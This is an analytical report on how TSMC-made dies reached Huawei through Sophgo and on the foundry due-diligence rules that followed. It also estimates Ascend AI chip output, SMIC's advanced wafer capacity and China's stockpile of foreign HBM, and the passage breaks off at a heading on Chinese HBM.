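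The transistors are much harder to disguise. The laboratory cuts a very thin slice from the die and views it in an electron microscope, which shows individual fins, gates and wires. The foundry's process sets their spacing, which is hard to change for one customer. The gate pitches of TSMC's N6 and SMIC's N+2 differ by 6 nm. Across a row of 100 gates, that adds up to 600 nm, which is easy to see at this magnification.

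SMIC's newer N+3 process has the same gate pitch as N6, so an analyst who measured only gate pitch could confuse the two. The height of the standard cells and the pitch of the lowest wires differ, so laboratories measure several features and compare them with those of dies whose maker they already know.

### From the teardown to Sophgo

News that TSMC had produced Huawei AI chips broke on October 22, 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) cited people familiar with an unpublished TechInsights report on at least one of Huawei's best accelerators. The article described the finding as a sign that China still struggled to make enough advanced chips of its own. TSMC notified the US government.

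TSMC also stopped supplying Sophgo, which had ordered a chip that closely resembled Huawei's, according to a Reuters report cited in Shilov's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments to firm suspected acting as a Huawei*. Sophgo said it obeyed the law and had no business relationship with Huawei. It investigated internally and sent TSMC a report meant to clear it.

Reuters later gave more detail on the suspected route. According to TechSpot's summary, two unnamed sources said that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it on to TSMC. TrendForce's *Huawei's Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024), also citing unnamed industry sources, reports that the intermediary then has the silicon shipped to China, where other companies cut it up and package it with memory to make AI processors. TSMC would then never see the finished product.

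The match is hard to explain innocently. The TSMC die was the main processor of Huawei's own product, unlike the many ordinary accelerator parts that Huawei can buy on the open market without their makers' knowledge. Another firm could not have designed the die independently, and would have had little reason to order it in such quantities without Huawei. The public evidence does not show who at Sophgo knew where the dies were going.

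Sophgo's known ownership links were to Bitmain, a Chinese maker of cryptocurrency-mining equipment, rather than to Huawei. According to company records cited by TrendForce, Bitmain's co-founder Micree Zhan still held more than 20% of Sophgo through several layers of shareholders. TrendForce also mentions earlier ties between Bitmain and Huawei and says that former Huawei employees held senior posts at Sophgo when it started. These links hint at a connection between Sophgo and Huawei, but many Chinese technology firms employ former Huawei staff.

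The US government acted before it had all the facts. In November 2024, the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or better to China if customers could use them for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

### How many dies did Huawei get?

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei had all of them. Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C set to replace*, which draws partly on SemiAnalysis, gives a higher estimate of enough silicon for nearly three million "Ascend chips". A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) cites SemiAnalysis in reporting "millions" of dies and wafers worth roughly $500 million.

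The value and the counts can be checked against each other:

working dies = (money spent / price per wafer) × dies per wafer × yield

TSMC does not publish its prices, so this estimate assumes $10,000 for a 7 nm wafer. At that price, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers. About 80 dies of this size fit on each wafer, which makes 4 million dies before losses to defects.

The yield of Huawei's die can be estimated from that of Nvidia's A100 die, which was larger, at 826 mm². According to CSIS, about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies had no defects when it moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. In the simple yield model described earlier, that implies about 0.0011 defects per mm² and a yield of 49% for Huawei's die. Sophgo's orders would then have supplied about 2 million working dies. But TSMC had three more years to improve the process before it made Huawei's dies. If it halved the number of defects per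 mm² in that time, the yield would be 70% and the total 2.8 million.

| Assumed price per wafer | Wafers for $500 million | Working dies at 49% yield | At 60% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 62,500 | 2.5 million | 3.0 million | 3.5 million |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 2.0 million | 2.4 million | 2.8 million |
| $12,000 | about 41,700 | 1.6 million | 2.0 million | 2.3 million |

Both published figures are therefore plausible, and the gap between them is no larger than the uncertainty about price and yield. The higher figure, three million, must refer to dies or to Ascend 910Bs, which have one die each. Three million Ascend 910Cs would need six million dies, which even with no defects would take 75,000 wafers at less than $6,700 each.

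The $500 million figure is less reliable than the arithmetic suggests, because analysts may have derived it from the $1 billion penalty that Reuters reported as possible in April 2025. The law allows penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, and $500 million is exactly half of $1 billion. The officials' figure of 2 million seems to come from a separate source, which makes its agreement with the $500 million figure more reassuring.

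Two to three million dies was a large supply by Chinese standards. According to CSIS's industry sources, about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025. At that rate, if Huawei put all the dies into 910Cs, which use two dies each, it could make between 750,000 and 1.1 million of them, or roughly 600,000 to 900,000 H100-equivalents. For comparison, Nvidia reportedly shipped China a million H20s, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, in 2024. One of CSIS's sources said that SMIC got only about 16 fully working 910B dies from a wafer. SMIC would therefore have needed 125,000 wafers to make 2 million dies, while TSMC would have needed about 50,000 at a yield of 49%.

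### The checks that failed

TSMC and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had ways to catch such an order. The August 2020 rules already applied to it, but in practice the checks relied mostly on the customer's identity and what the customer said about the chip.

| Check | Carried out by | What it covered | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List screening | TSMC | Whether the customer was on the list | Who had designed the chip and who would receive it |
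| Performance thresholds | TSMC, using the customer's figures | Whether the declared chip needed a licence | Whether the figures were true |
| Warning sign for AI chips, from October 2023 | TSMC | Products with over 50 billion transistors and HBM | Smaller dies, and dies that another firm would package |
| Licence review | BIS | Chips for which someone had applied for a licence | Orders that the foundry had cleared itself |

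BIS introduced the warning sign in the third row, known as Red Flag 19, so that foundries could spot an AI chip regardless of what the customer claimed. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why it was not enough. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could still exceed the performance thresholds, and foundries had no guidance on how to verify what customers told them. A customer could also order a die just below the limit and have another company build it into a more powerful package.

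Huawei's die was probably below the limit. Nvidia's A100, also made on a TSMC 7 nm process, has about 54 billion transistors on 826 mm². At the same density, the 910B's die would have about 44 billion, so one die packaged with HBM would not have raised the flag. A 910C, with two such dies, would have about 87 billion. TSMC could have recognised the 910C as an AI chip without information from the customer, but someone else was assembling it in China.

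A foundry has the complete pattern of every layer of a chip, but BIS names two obstacles to using it to find out what the chip does. Contracts can forbid foundries from analysing confidential design files, and even with permission, it is hard to work out a chip's performance from such a file. Foundries offer confidentiality as part of their service because their customers compete with one another.

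TSMC was still better placed than most to be suspicious, because it had made the first Ascend 910 and knew the product line. After the teardown, it could connect Huawei's die to Sophgo's order. If TSMC had compared the order with the designs of sanctioned former customers, it might have noticed a resemblance earlier, though the 910B's die was a substantial redesign. It could also have asked which of Sophgo's products used hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of large AI dies.

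BIS was in an even weaker position. It could examine licence applications, but a foundry that believed a chip was below the thresholds had no reason to apply. It also received no regular reports on how many advanced chips each designer was ordering. According to CSIS, BIS has fewer than 600 staff and a budget of just under $200 million to oversee all US exports with both civilian and military uses.

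### The foundry rule of January 2025

On January 15, 2025, BIS added Sophgo and 15 other firms to the Entity List. BIS's announcement, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), accused them of acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance Chinese chip production, but did not mention Huawei.

The agency published a second rule the same day, now usually called the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which reversed the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that any logic chip made on a process of about 16 nm or better is a restricted AI chip and needs a licence, wherever in the world it is going. There are three ways to overcome the presumption:

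- A designer whom BIS has approved or authorised declares that the chip is below the performance threshold.
- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other embargoed destinations, and verifies the number of transistors in the finished product.
- A packaging company on an approved list verifies that number.

BIS chose the process node and the transistor count because companies in the supply chain can check them. A foundry always knows which process it is using, and it can determine the final transistor count with the packaging company. The packaging checks would have blocked the route that Sophgo's dies reportedly took, because Sophgo could no longer have collected bare dies by promising that the finished chips would be harmless.

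The initial lists named 24 packaging companies and 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Firms with headquarters or a parent company in China cannot join, because BIS thinks they could be pressured to give foundries false information. Designers based in Taiwan or in countries that cooperate on export controls can count as "authorised" before they are approved. In April 2026, BIS (2026) extended their application deadline to December 31, 2026.

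Foundries must report to BIS every quarter the names and quantities of the products they sell to authorised designers. They must also complete a form about each customer, with questions such as whether a freight company is listed as the final destination or whether anyone appears to be overpaying. The quarterly reports could have drawn attention to Sophgo's volumes, but they do not cover approved designers, so they are not a full count of TSMC's output. CSIS warns that an approved company could be tempted to act as a front for Huawei.

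The rule set out when a chip counted as restricted, but the worldwide licence requirement came from another regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Senator Elizabeth Warren argued in a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that this had reopened the route through third countries. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had testified that supplying AI chips to a Chinese front company would still be illegal, but he had not confirmed that BIS was enforcing the worldwide requirement.

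Republicans raised similar concerns. Taipei Times' *Senators urge US government to close chip loophole* (2026) reports that a Republican and a Democratic senator asked for tighter rules on chips made for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. In August, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, warned that foundries might feel free to send bare dies to unapproved designers outside China, though as far as he knew, TSMC and the other foundries had still followed the rule. Alper of Reuters reports that Commerce, Huawei, Sophgo and TSMC did not respond to questions about the letter.

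BIS settled most of this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the worldwide reach of the controls on foreign-made AI chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). It also leaves foundries fewer ways to clear a chip from a designer that is neither approved nor authorised.

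Before the new US rules, TSMC could decide, based on their computing power, that some Chinese designs did not need a licence, and some Chinese AI firms were still using its 7 nm process. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs as new US rules close manufacturing* (2026), citing two people familiar with the matter, reports that TSMC has now halted affected orders at 16 nm and below unless the customer obtains a US licence. Affected Chinese designers can generally still use the older 28 nm and 40 nm processes if their chips need neither HBM nor advanced packaging.

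TSMC's new guidance also requires closer checks on customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries abroad. The packaging and shipping checks address the weakness that Sophgo's orders exposed. Ownership checks would have helped less with Sophgo, because its known shareholders linked it to Bitmain rather than Huawei.

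### The penalty case and other intermediaries

Two years after the discovery, there is no public sign that TSMC has paid a penalty. The figure of $1 billion or more comes from the April 2025 Reuters report. The US government had taken no official action by then, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*. The Commerce Department usually begins such a case with a proposed charging letter, which lists the violations and gives the company 30 days to respond.

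Notebookcheck appears to have been mistaken when it wrote in October 2025 that TSMC had already been fined $1 billion. In February 2026, BIS (2026) described a penalty of about $252 million against Applied Materials as its second-highest ever. If TSMC had paid $1 billion, that penalty would have ranked third at best, because Seagate, a hard drive maker, had paid $300 million in 2023. In August 2026, Moolenaar still called the TSMC penalty "potential" in his letter.

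The $1 billion is better read as a legal maximum than as a forecast. Seagate's $300 million penalty was about 27% of the value of the drives it shipped to Huawei, which were worth $1.1 billion. In June 2026, BIS (2026) announced a $36 million settlement with the German company Bosch, about 50% of the value of the $72 million in sensors and similar parts for Huawei that the case covered. At those proportions, a penalty based on $500 million would be $136 million or $250 million. TSMC's penalty could differ a lot from either, depending on what investigators conclude it knew or should have known.

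Sophgo may not have been the only intermediary. Moolenaar says in his letter that TSMC has cut ties with other firms over similar concerns, but he does not name them or say how much they ordered. CSIS refers to "shell companies" in the plural, and TrendForce's sources call Huawei's use of proxies an open secret in the industry. This evidence is not enough to add a number for other firms to the estimate, but if they did obtain dies for Huawei, a total based only on Sophgo's orders would be too low.

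### The 910C teardown and the limits of small samples

TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the Ascend 910C. The findings became public that autumn. According to Notebookcheck, which drew on Bloomberg's report, the chip contained TSMC dies and older-generation HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei's best AI chip thus depended on foreign suppliers for both logic and memory.

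The finding did not necessarily mean that new TSMC dies were still reaching Huawei. TSMC said that the die was the same as the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production had since stopped. This is plausible because Huawei had a large stock, which Notebookcheck reported would last until the summer of 2026. Huawei could also have bought the memory before the HBM controls took effect in December 2024.

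US politicians drew broader conclusions. In a letter quoted in *Moolenaar* (2025), the chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote that the available evidence suggested Huawei's flagship chip "was not made in China, but in Taiwan and South Korea". That fairly describes the silicon that TechInsights examined. Whether the finding can be extended to most 910Cs depends on how many chips TechInsights opened and where they came from.

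Suppose that a share p of all 910Cs contain dies from SMIC or anyone else, and the rest contain TSMC dies. If a laboratory picks n chips at random, the chance that all of them have TSMC dies is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is large, this outcome is very unlikely. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would make it less than 5% likely. The largest share that remains possible is then

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

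| Chips opened, all with TSMC dies | Largest share of other chips still possible, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 2 | 78% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Finding TSMC dies in one chip proves that they reached Huawei, but gives almost no information about how common they are. Even if ten chips out of ten had TSMC dies, up to 26% of all 910Cs could still contain dies from elsewhere. If one chip in a hundred had dies from a different source, inspectors would need to open 299 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one (last row). Teardowns destroy the chips, and electron microscopy of each takes skilled work, so a sample that large would be expensive.

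The formula also assumes that the sample is random, which teardown firms can rarely arrange because they take what they can buy, often from resellers. Ten chips from the same server may all contain dies from one delivery, in which case they provide little more information than a single chip. If Huawei used up its TSMC dies first and then switched to SMIC, a sample from early 2025 would also overstate TSMC's share of later production. Inspectors with access to data centres could get a more representative sample by choosing serial numbers at random across production dates.

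Even with an exact share, an analyst could not calculate how many TSMC dies Huawei had used without knowing the total number of Ascend chips, which Huawei does not publish.

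## How many Ascend chips are made, and how many could SMIC supply?

Huawei probably made about 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and may make about 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would provide less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's likely output. Analysts have no production figures from Huawei, so they work from leaked plans, supplies of parts and estimates of SMIC's capacity. Their figures differ partly because they count different things. They also disagree about whether SMIC can make enough logic dies.

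### The main estimates

The lowest figure comes from US officials, who thought Huawei could produce no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, according to a 2026 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. SemiAnalysis had already rejected that number in September 2025. It modeled the supply of memory and of logic dies from TSMC and SMIC, and estimated 507,000 chips for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expected output to fall to about 300,000 in 2026 unless Huawei got more foreign memory.

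Later that month, Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported, citing people familiar with Huawei's internal plans, that the company aimed to make up to 1 million dies in 2025 and up to 1.6 million in 2026. In December, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used deliberately generous figures of 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027 to test how far Huawei could catch up.

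In the most recent detailed estimate, published in 2026, Epoch AI added up the number of chips that each of Huawei's memory sources could support and got 1.5 million for the year. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expects the same number. The two figures are not fully independent, because half of Epoch AI's total, 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, comes from a press report of Huawei's production target.

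| Source | Date | Unit | 2025 | 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US officials, cited by the House Select Committee on the CCP | 2025 | chips | at most 200,000 | none | unpublished assessment |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | packages | 805,000 | about 300,000 without more foreign memory | model of dies and memory |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | dies | up to 1 million | up to 1.6 million | Huawei's internal plans |
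| Council on Foreign Relations | December 2025 | chips | 800,000 | 2 million | deliberately high assumption |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | packages | 800,000 | 1.5 million | model of memory supply |

### Why the numbers seem to disagree

Bloomberg's 1.6 million is a count of dies and Epoch AI's 1.5 million is a count of packages, so the two figures are further apart than they look. According to Bloomberg, Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs, which have two dies each, and 100,000 of a new chip with four. That adds up to exactly 1.6 million dies but only 700,000 packages. Epoch AI's 1.5 million packages would need 3 million dies, at two dies each.

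The 950PR explains most of this gap. Bloomberg's sources described only two types of chip for 2026, and apparently neither was the 950PR. Without the 950PR, Epoch AI's estimate also falls to 750,000 packages. The match is partly coincidence, because Epoch AI expects fewer 910Cs than Huawei had planned and more 950DTs, which it says have two dies rather than four.

Huawei told customers it would have 200,000 910Cs to sell by the end of 2025, and it reserved about 100,000 more for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects. Those 300,000 chips would use 600,000 dies. If the other 400,000 dies in the plan went into single-die 910Bs, Huawei's total would be 700,000 packages, not far below SemiAnalysis's 805,000. But SemiAnalysis's total includes more than twice as many 910Cs, and counting dies instead of packages would not explain that difference.

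Bloomberg's figures include dies that Huawei already had in stock, so they do not measure SMIC's production. Huawei used 2.0 to 2.2 million dies in finished chips in 2024 and 2025, by SemiAnalysis's count of packages. If a quarter of packages failed in assembly, Huawei would have needed 2.6 to 3.0 million. The nearly three million dies that SemiAnalysis thinks came from TSMC could have supplied almost all the Ascend chips made in those two years, so high output in 2025 is weak evidence that SMIC was making AI dies in volume.

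Plans can also differ from deliveries. Bloomberg's projections assume certain yields, but its sources called actual yields underwhelming. The market research firm IDC estimated that Chinese companies delivered 1.65 million AI chips in 2025 and that Huawei gained the most, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. If Huawei had made only 200,000, its smaller rivals would have had to deliver the other 1.45 million, which seems unlikely.

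IDC's count is probably broader than the others, though. It puts Nvidia's deliveries in China alone at 2.2 million cards, almost half of the 4.5 million chips Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold worldwide. The US officials may have been counting something narrower, since their upper limit of 200,000 equals the number of 910Cs Huawei had promised to outside customers.

### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

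Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips in 2026 as Nvidia, whose output Epoch AI puts at 5.9 million. The gap in computing power is much larger. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, each worth about half an H100, and 430,000 910Cs, each worth nearly 0.8, or together about 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's chips average almost 4 H100-equivalents each, for a total of 23 million.

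Huawei's share on this measure is just under 4%, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's margins of error. The Council on Foreign Relations gets a similar result even though it assumes half a million more Huawei chips in 2026. It puts Huawei's output at about 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Huawei makes more chips each year, but the percentage falls because Nvidia's output of computing power grows faster.

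Errors in the count of Ascend chips therefore matter less to a world total than to an estimate of China's holdings. If Huawei made 50% more chips than Epoch AI estimates, the extra 440,000 H100-equivalents would be about 2% of Nvidia's output for the year. But under an agreement that set a separate ceiling for China, the same error would leave a third of Huawei's production uncounted.

### How many advanced wafers can SMIC process?

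Fabs usually state their capacity in wafer starts per month, the number of new wafers they can begin to process. SemiAnalysis estimates SMIC's capacity for 7 nm-class and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calls these figures conservative. CSIS's industry sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*.

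Nikkei Asia's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output* gives a much lower figure than SemiAnalysis's 45,000. Two people told the newspaper that China's output of advanced chips was under 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years. One of them said the country wanted another 500,000 by 2030. The article appeared after Huawei launched the Kirin 9030 in late 2025, so its output figure covers roughly the same period as SemiAnalysis's.

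The figures may measure different things. SemiAnalysis estimates how much the installed machines could process, while Nikkei Asia's sources described output, which lags behind while engineers bring new lines into use. However, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives a range of 30,000 to 50,000 for all capacity at 22 nm and below in 2025. That range includes processes older than 7 nm, so it fits the lower figure better.

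This gap is large for anyone trying to count chips from outside. At the yields assumed below, the extra 25,000 wafers a month could provide logic dies for about 7.5 million Ascend 950s a year, five times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's total output in 2026.

SMIC's financial results are weak evidence of how many Ascend chips it could supply. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but this figure covers all its fabs, most of which make older kinds of chip. Revenue reached another record in the third quarter. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than SMIC expected, but co-chief executive Zhao Haijun's examples were power-management-type chips, specialty memory and controllers,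 which generally do not need a 7 nm process.

Zhao said in November 2026 that some machines now take more than 24 months to arrive (Pan and Baptista, 2026, *SMIC says AI chip supply chain will remain tight through 2027*). SMIC would therefore need to have ordered some of the equipment for its 2027 expansion in 2025 or earlier. If it did not, 80,000 wafers a month by 2027 looks optimistic.

Other Chinese companies are adding capacity. Hua Hong's 7 nm line should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Fabs linked to Huawei appear to be expanding more slowly than suggested by reports SemiAnalysis cited in 2025, which said they could together produce more than SMIC within a year. Nikkei Asia later described one of them, PengXinWei, as a base for research and pilot production, and another, Dongguan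 Guangmao, as still preparing to make advanced chips.

### Who else wants the wafers?

Huawei's phones probably use more of SMIC's advanced wafers than any other product. Huawei has shipped over 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. If they all had a 137 mm² die like the Kirin 9020's and 70% of those dies worked, each wafer would supply about 320 working dies. Huawei would then have needed about 310,000 wafers, or roughly 8,300 a month since the Kirin 9000S came out in late summer 2023. Some of these products may use smaller dies or older processes, so the number of advanced wafers could be lower.

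Phone chips are also better business for SMIC at low yields because their dies are small. SemiAnalysis thinks SMIC could still move capacity to AI chips quickly. Other Chinese phone makers, such as Xiaomi and Oppo, can have TSMC make their processors, so SMIC does not have to supply the whole domestic phone market.

Competition among AI chip designers is growing. Cambricon alone wants to make 500,000 chips in 2026, and Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC could give it more wafers only by taking them from other important customers. Liang and Li (2026) argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that manufacturing capacity limits China's effort to replace Nvidia more immediately than chip design does.

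Central and local governments, as well as price, help determine how much capacity each chip designer gets, according to Nikkei Asia's sources. Huawei gets the most support, followed by Cambricon, Alibaba's chip arm T-Head, the server maker Sugon, and smaller firms such as Moore Threads and MetaX. If wafers are scarce, Huawei is likely to be the last of these companies to lose supply.

### From wafers to packages

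Making a million Ascend 950s a year would take 5 to 6% of SMIC's capacity, which SemiAnalysis estimates at 60,000 wafers a month for 2026. This assumes the 35% yield from the earlier example, where a wafer holds about 143 of the 950's dies and gives 25 packages. A million packages would then need about 40,000 wafers a year, or 3,300 a month.

The 35% assumes that SMIC's N+3 process has as few defects as N+2. The table also shows a better case and a worse one. The worse case starts from a 5% yield on Ascend dies, the lowest the House committee gives. If that figure is for the 910C's larger dies, the same defect density would give a 16.5% yield on 400 mm² dies. The last three columns allow for assembly losses of 25%, based on CSIS's figure for the 910C.

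| Yield at 400 mm² | Packages per wafer | Wafers a month for a million packages | The same, if 75% survive assembly | Share of 60,000 | Share of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 12 | 7,100 | 9,400 | 16% | 47% |
| 35% | 25 | 3,300 | 4,400 | 7% | 22% |
| 52% | 37 | 2,200 | 3,000 | 5% | 15% |

Even in the worst case, a million Ascend 950s would not use up SMIC's advanced capacity. But the 950 and Huawei's latest phone chips both need the newer N+3 process, and no public capacity figure separates N+3 from N+2. If only a third of the 60,000 wafers were on N+3 lines, the last column would apply.

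The calculation also treats capacity as constant, although SMIC is adding machines during the year and chips take months to finish after a wafer enters the fab. It ignores the other silicon in each package. The 950PR, for example, appears to have separate input/output dies, though SMIC could make these on an older process. Above all, it assumes that Huawei has enough memory for every package.

### Do logic dies still limit output?

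SemiAnalysis argued in September 2025 that they would soon stop doing so. In its model, SMIC needed at most 20,000 wafers a month to make "millions" of Ascend dies a month. It presumably meant millions a year, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, even before defects. SemiAnalysis also pointed out that Chinese trade negotiators had asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC. This suggests that they saw memory as the more urgent problem, though they may have thought it the easier concession to win.

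The House committee came to a different view in its 2026 report, which states that SMIC "has yet to produce advanced logic chips at production volume". The evidence comes from the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025):

- The United States and its partners have 35 to 38 times as much capacity for advanced logic as China, after adjusting for quality.
- Only 5 to 20% of Ascend dies work, compared with 60 to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell.
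- All known teardowns of Huawei's AI chips have found stockpiled foreign components.

The capacity ratio shows that China is far behind, but neither it nor the yields show that SMIC has too few wafers for Huawei. Even at the lowest yield in the table, SMIC's wafers would be enough for a million packages. The teardowns are stronger evidence, and together with the size of Huawei's TSMC stock, they mean there was little public proof by the end of 2025 that SMIC had made Ascend dies in large numbers.

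But the committee's statement is too broad if taken literally, because phone processors are also advanced logic chips. Teardowns have found SMIC's 7 nm-class dies in several generations of Huawei phones, most recently in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026). Huawei could not have sold tens of millions of these phones if SMIC had still been at the trial stage.

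SemiAnalysis estimated that with unlimited memory, Huawei could make over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but that depends on SMIC's yield. Five million chips would take 10 million dies. At the 14 working dies per wafer in the earlier example, SMIC would need about 59,000 wafers a month, nearly all its estimated capacity. At a 40% yield, it would need 26,000. SMIC may therefore be able to make more than enough logic dies for one or two million chips but too few for five million.

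The dispute over 2026 depends mostly on which capacity estimate is right. The table below adds up the wafers that SMIC's main known customers would need.

| Use | Assumption | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Kirin chips | average since late summer 2023 | 8,300 |
| 1.07 million Ascend 950s | 25 packages per wafer | 3,500 |
| 430,000 Ascend 910Cs | 7 packages per wafer, all dies from SMIC | 5,000 |
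| 500,000 Cambricon chips | one die each, 16 working dies per wafer | 2,600 |
| Total | | 19,400 |

The Cambricon row is the roughest estimate, because it assumes that each chip has only one die and that the die is as large as the 910C's. Assembly losses of 25% on the Ascends would raise the total to about 22,000 wafers. If SMIC can make 60,000 wafers a month, it could meet this demand with more than half its capacity left. If it can make fewer than 20,000, it would fall short, and a dozen other chipmakers would get nothing. If Huawei still has enough TSMC dies for its remaining 910Cs, SMIC would need 5,000 to 7,000 fewer wafers, and the lower capacity would be just about enough.

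Recent reports confirm that Ascend chips are scarce but don't show which component is limiting production. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei can't meet demand because its production capacity is limited. The company raised the price of the 950DT by 60% and told customers that component supply was tight. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, half the number that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Because the 950DT uses scarce HBM and the 950PR does not, a shortage of the 950DT alone would suggest that memory is the limiting component. But according to Tom's Hardware, the 750,000 950PRs that Huawei plans to make will probably fall short of demand too.

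Huawei gets wafers first, so it could be short of memory while Cambricon and the smaller designers are short of logic dies. This would reconcile SemiAnalysis's view of Huawei with the accounts of a general shortage from Nikkei Asia and from Liang and Li. On balance, the evidence favours SemiAnalysis's view for Huawei's current volumes, but not for the Chinese industry as a whole.

The Ascend 950 will be a better test than the 910C was. Its dies have a new design and a different size, so they cannot come from the stock that Sophgo ordered. If Huawei delivers 750,000 950PRs in 2026, a foundry must have made at least 1.5 million working dies for them, and SMIC is the only known foundry with enough capacity. Full-scale shipments were not due until the second half of the year, after the committee published its report.

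## Which foreign parts and machines does China's production still need?

SMIC can probably make enough logic dies for Huawei's current volumes, so the number of Ascend chips depends mainly on memory. About a third of the chips Huawei is likely to make in 2026 contain foreign HBM. The rest probably contain Chinese memory, but the factories that make it still rely heavily on foreign machines, as SMIC's do. Foreign companies' records of sales to China could therefore help an outsider estimate how many chips the country makes. This method works better for some inputs than for others, and it will stop working as Chinese suppliers replace foreign ones.

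### The stockpile of foreign HBM

Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM before the December 2024 controls took full effect, according to SemiAnalysis. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement and the compliance deadline. Samsung had failed to win orders from Western makers of AI chips, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the memory on to Huawei. Press reports had signalled the rule months in advance, which gave buyers time to order.

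Most of these stacks were HBM2E and held 16 GB each. An Ascend 910C uses eight, so the whole stockpile would have been enough for 1.6 million chips if none failed in assembly. Epoch AI estimates that 2.8 million stacks were left at the start of 2026, assuming that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks, and that 20% of packages failed. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. These finished chips contain 6.1 million stacks, and making them would have used 7.6 million, including those lost in failed packages. At the same failure rate, the remaining stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

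That result is sensitive to Huawei's share of the stockpile, because it is the difference between two large numbers. Huawei could make only 150,000 more 910Cs if it got 70% of the stacks, but 410,000 more if it got 90%.

### Alleged smuggling

SemiAnalysis alleges that HBM kept reaching China after the controls through two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia Electronics and Faraday. It says they supplied the memory attached to non-functional chips, presumably so that buyers could remove and reuse it. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis wrote that the two firms' revenue had returned to normal and that it believed this route had closed, though others might remain.

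No public records of such shipments exist, so Epoch AI estimates them from the distributors' monthly revenue. It treats revenue above the usual level as sales of smuggled HBM, divides it by an assumed price of $15 per GB, and assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei. Each step could be wrong. The distributors may have sold more of something else, and smuggling through other firms would not appear in their accounts. Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative and treats it as a scenario.

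For 2026, this method gives an estimate of enough smuggled HBM for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs. At 96 GB per chip and the assumed price of $15 per GB, that memory would be worth about $115 million. If smugglers charged $30 per GB, the same revenue would imply enough memory for half as many chips.

### Chinese HBM

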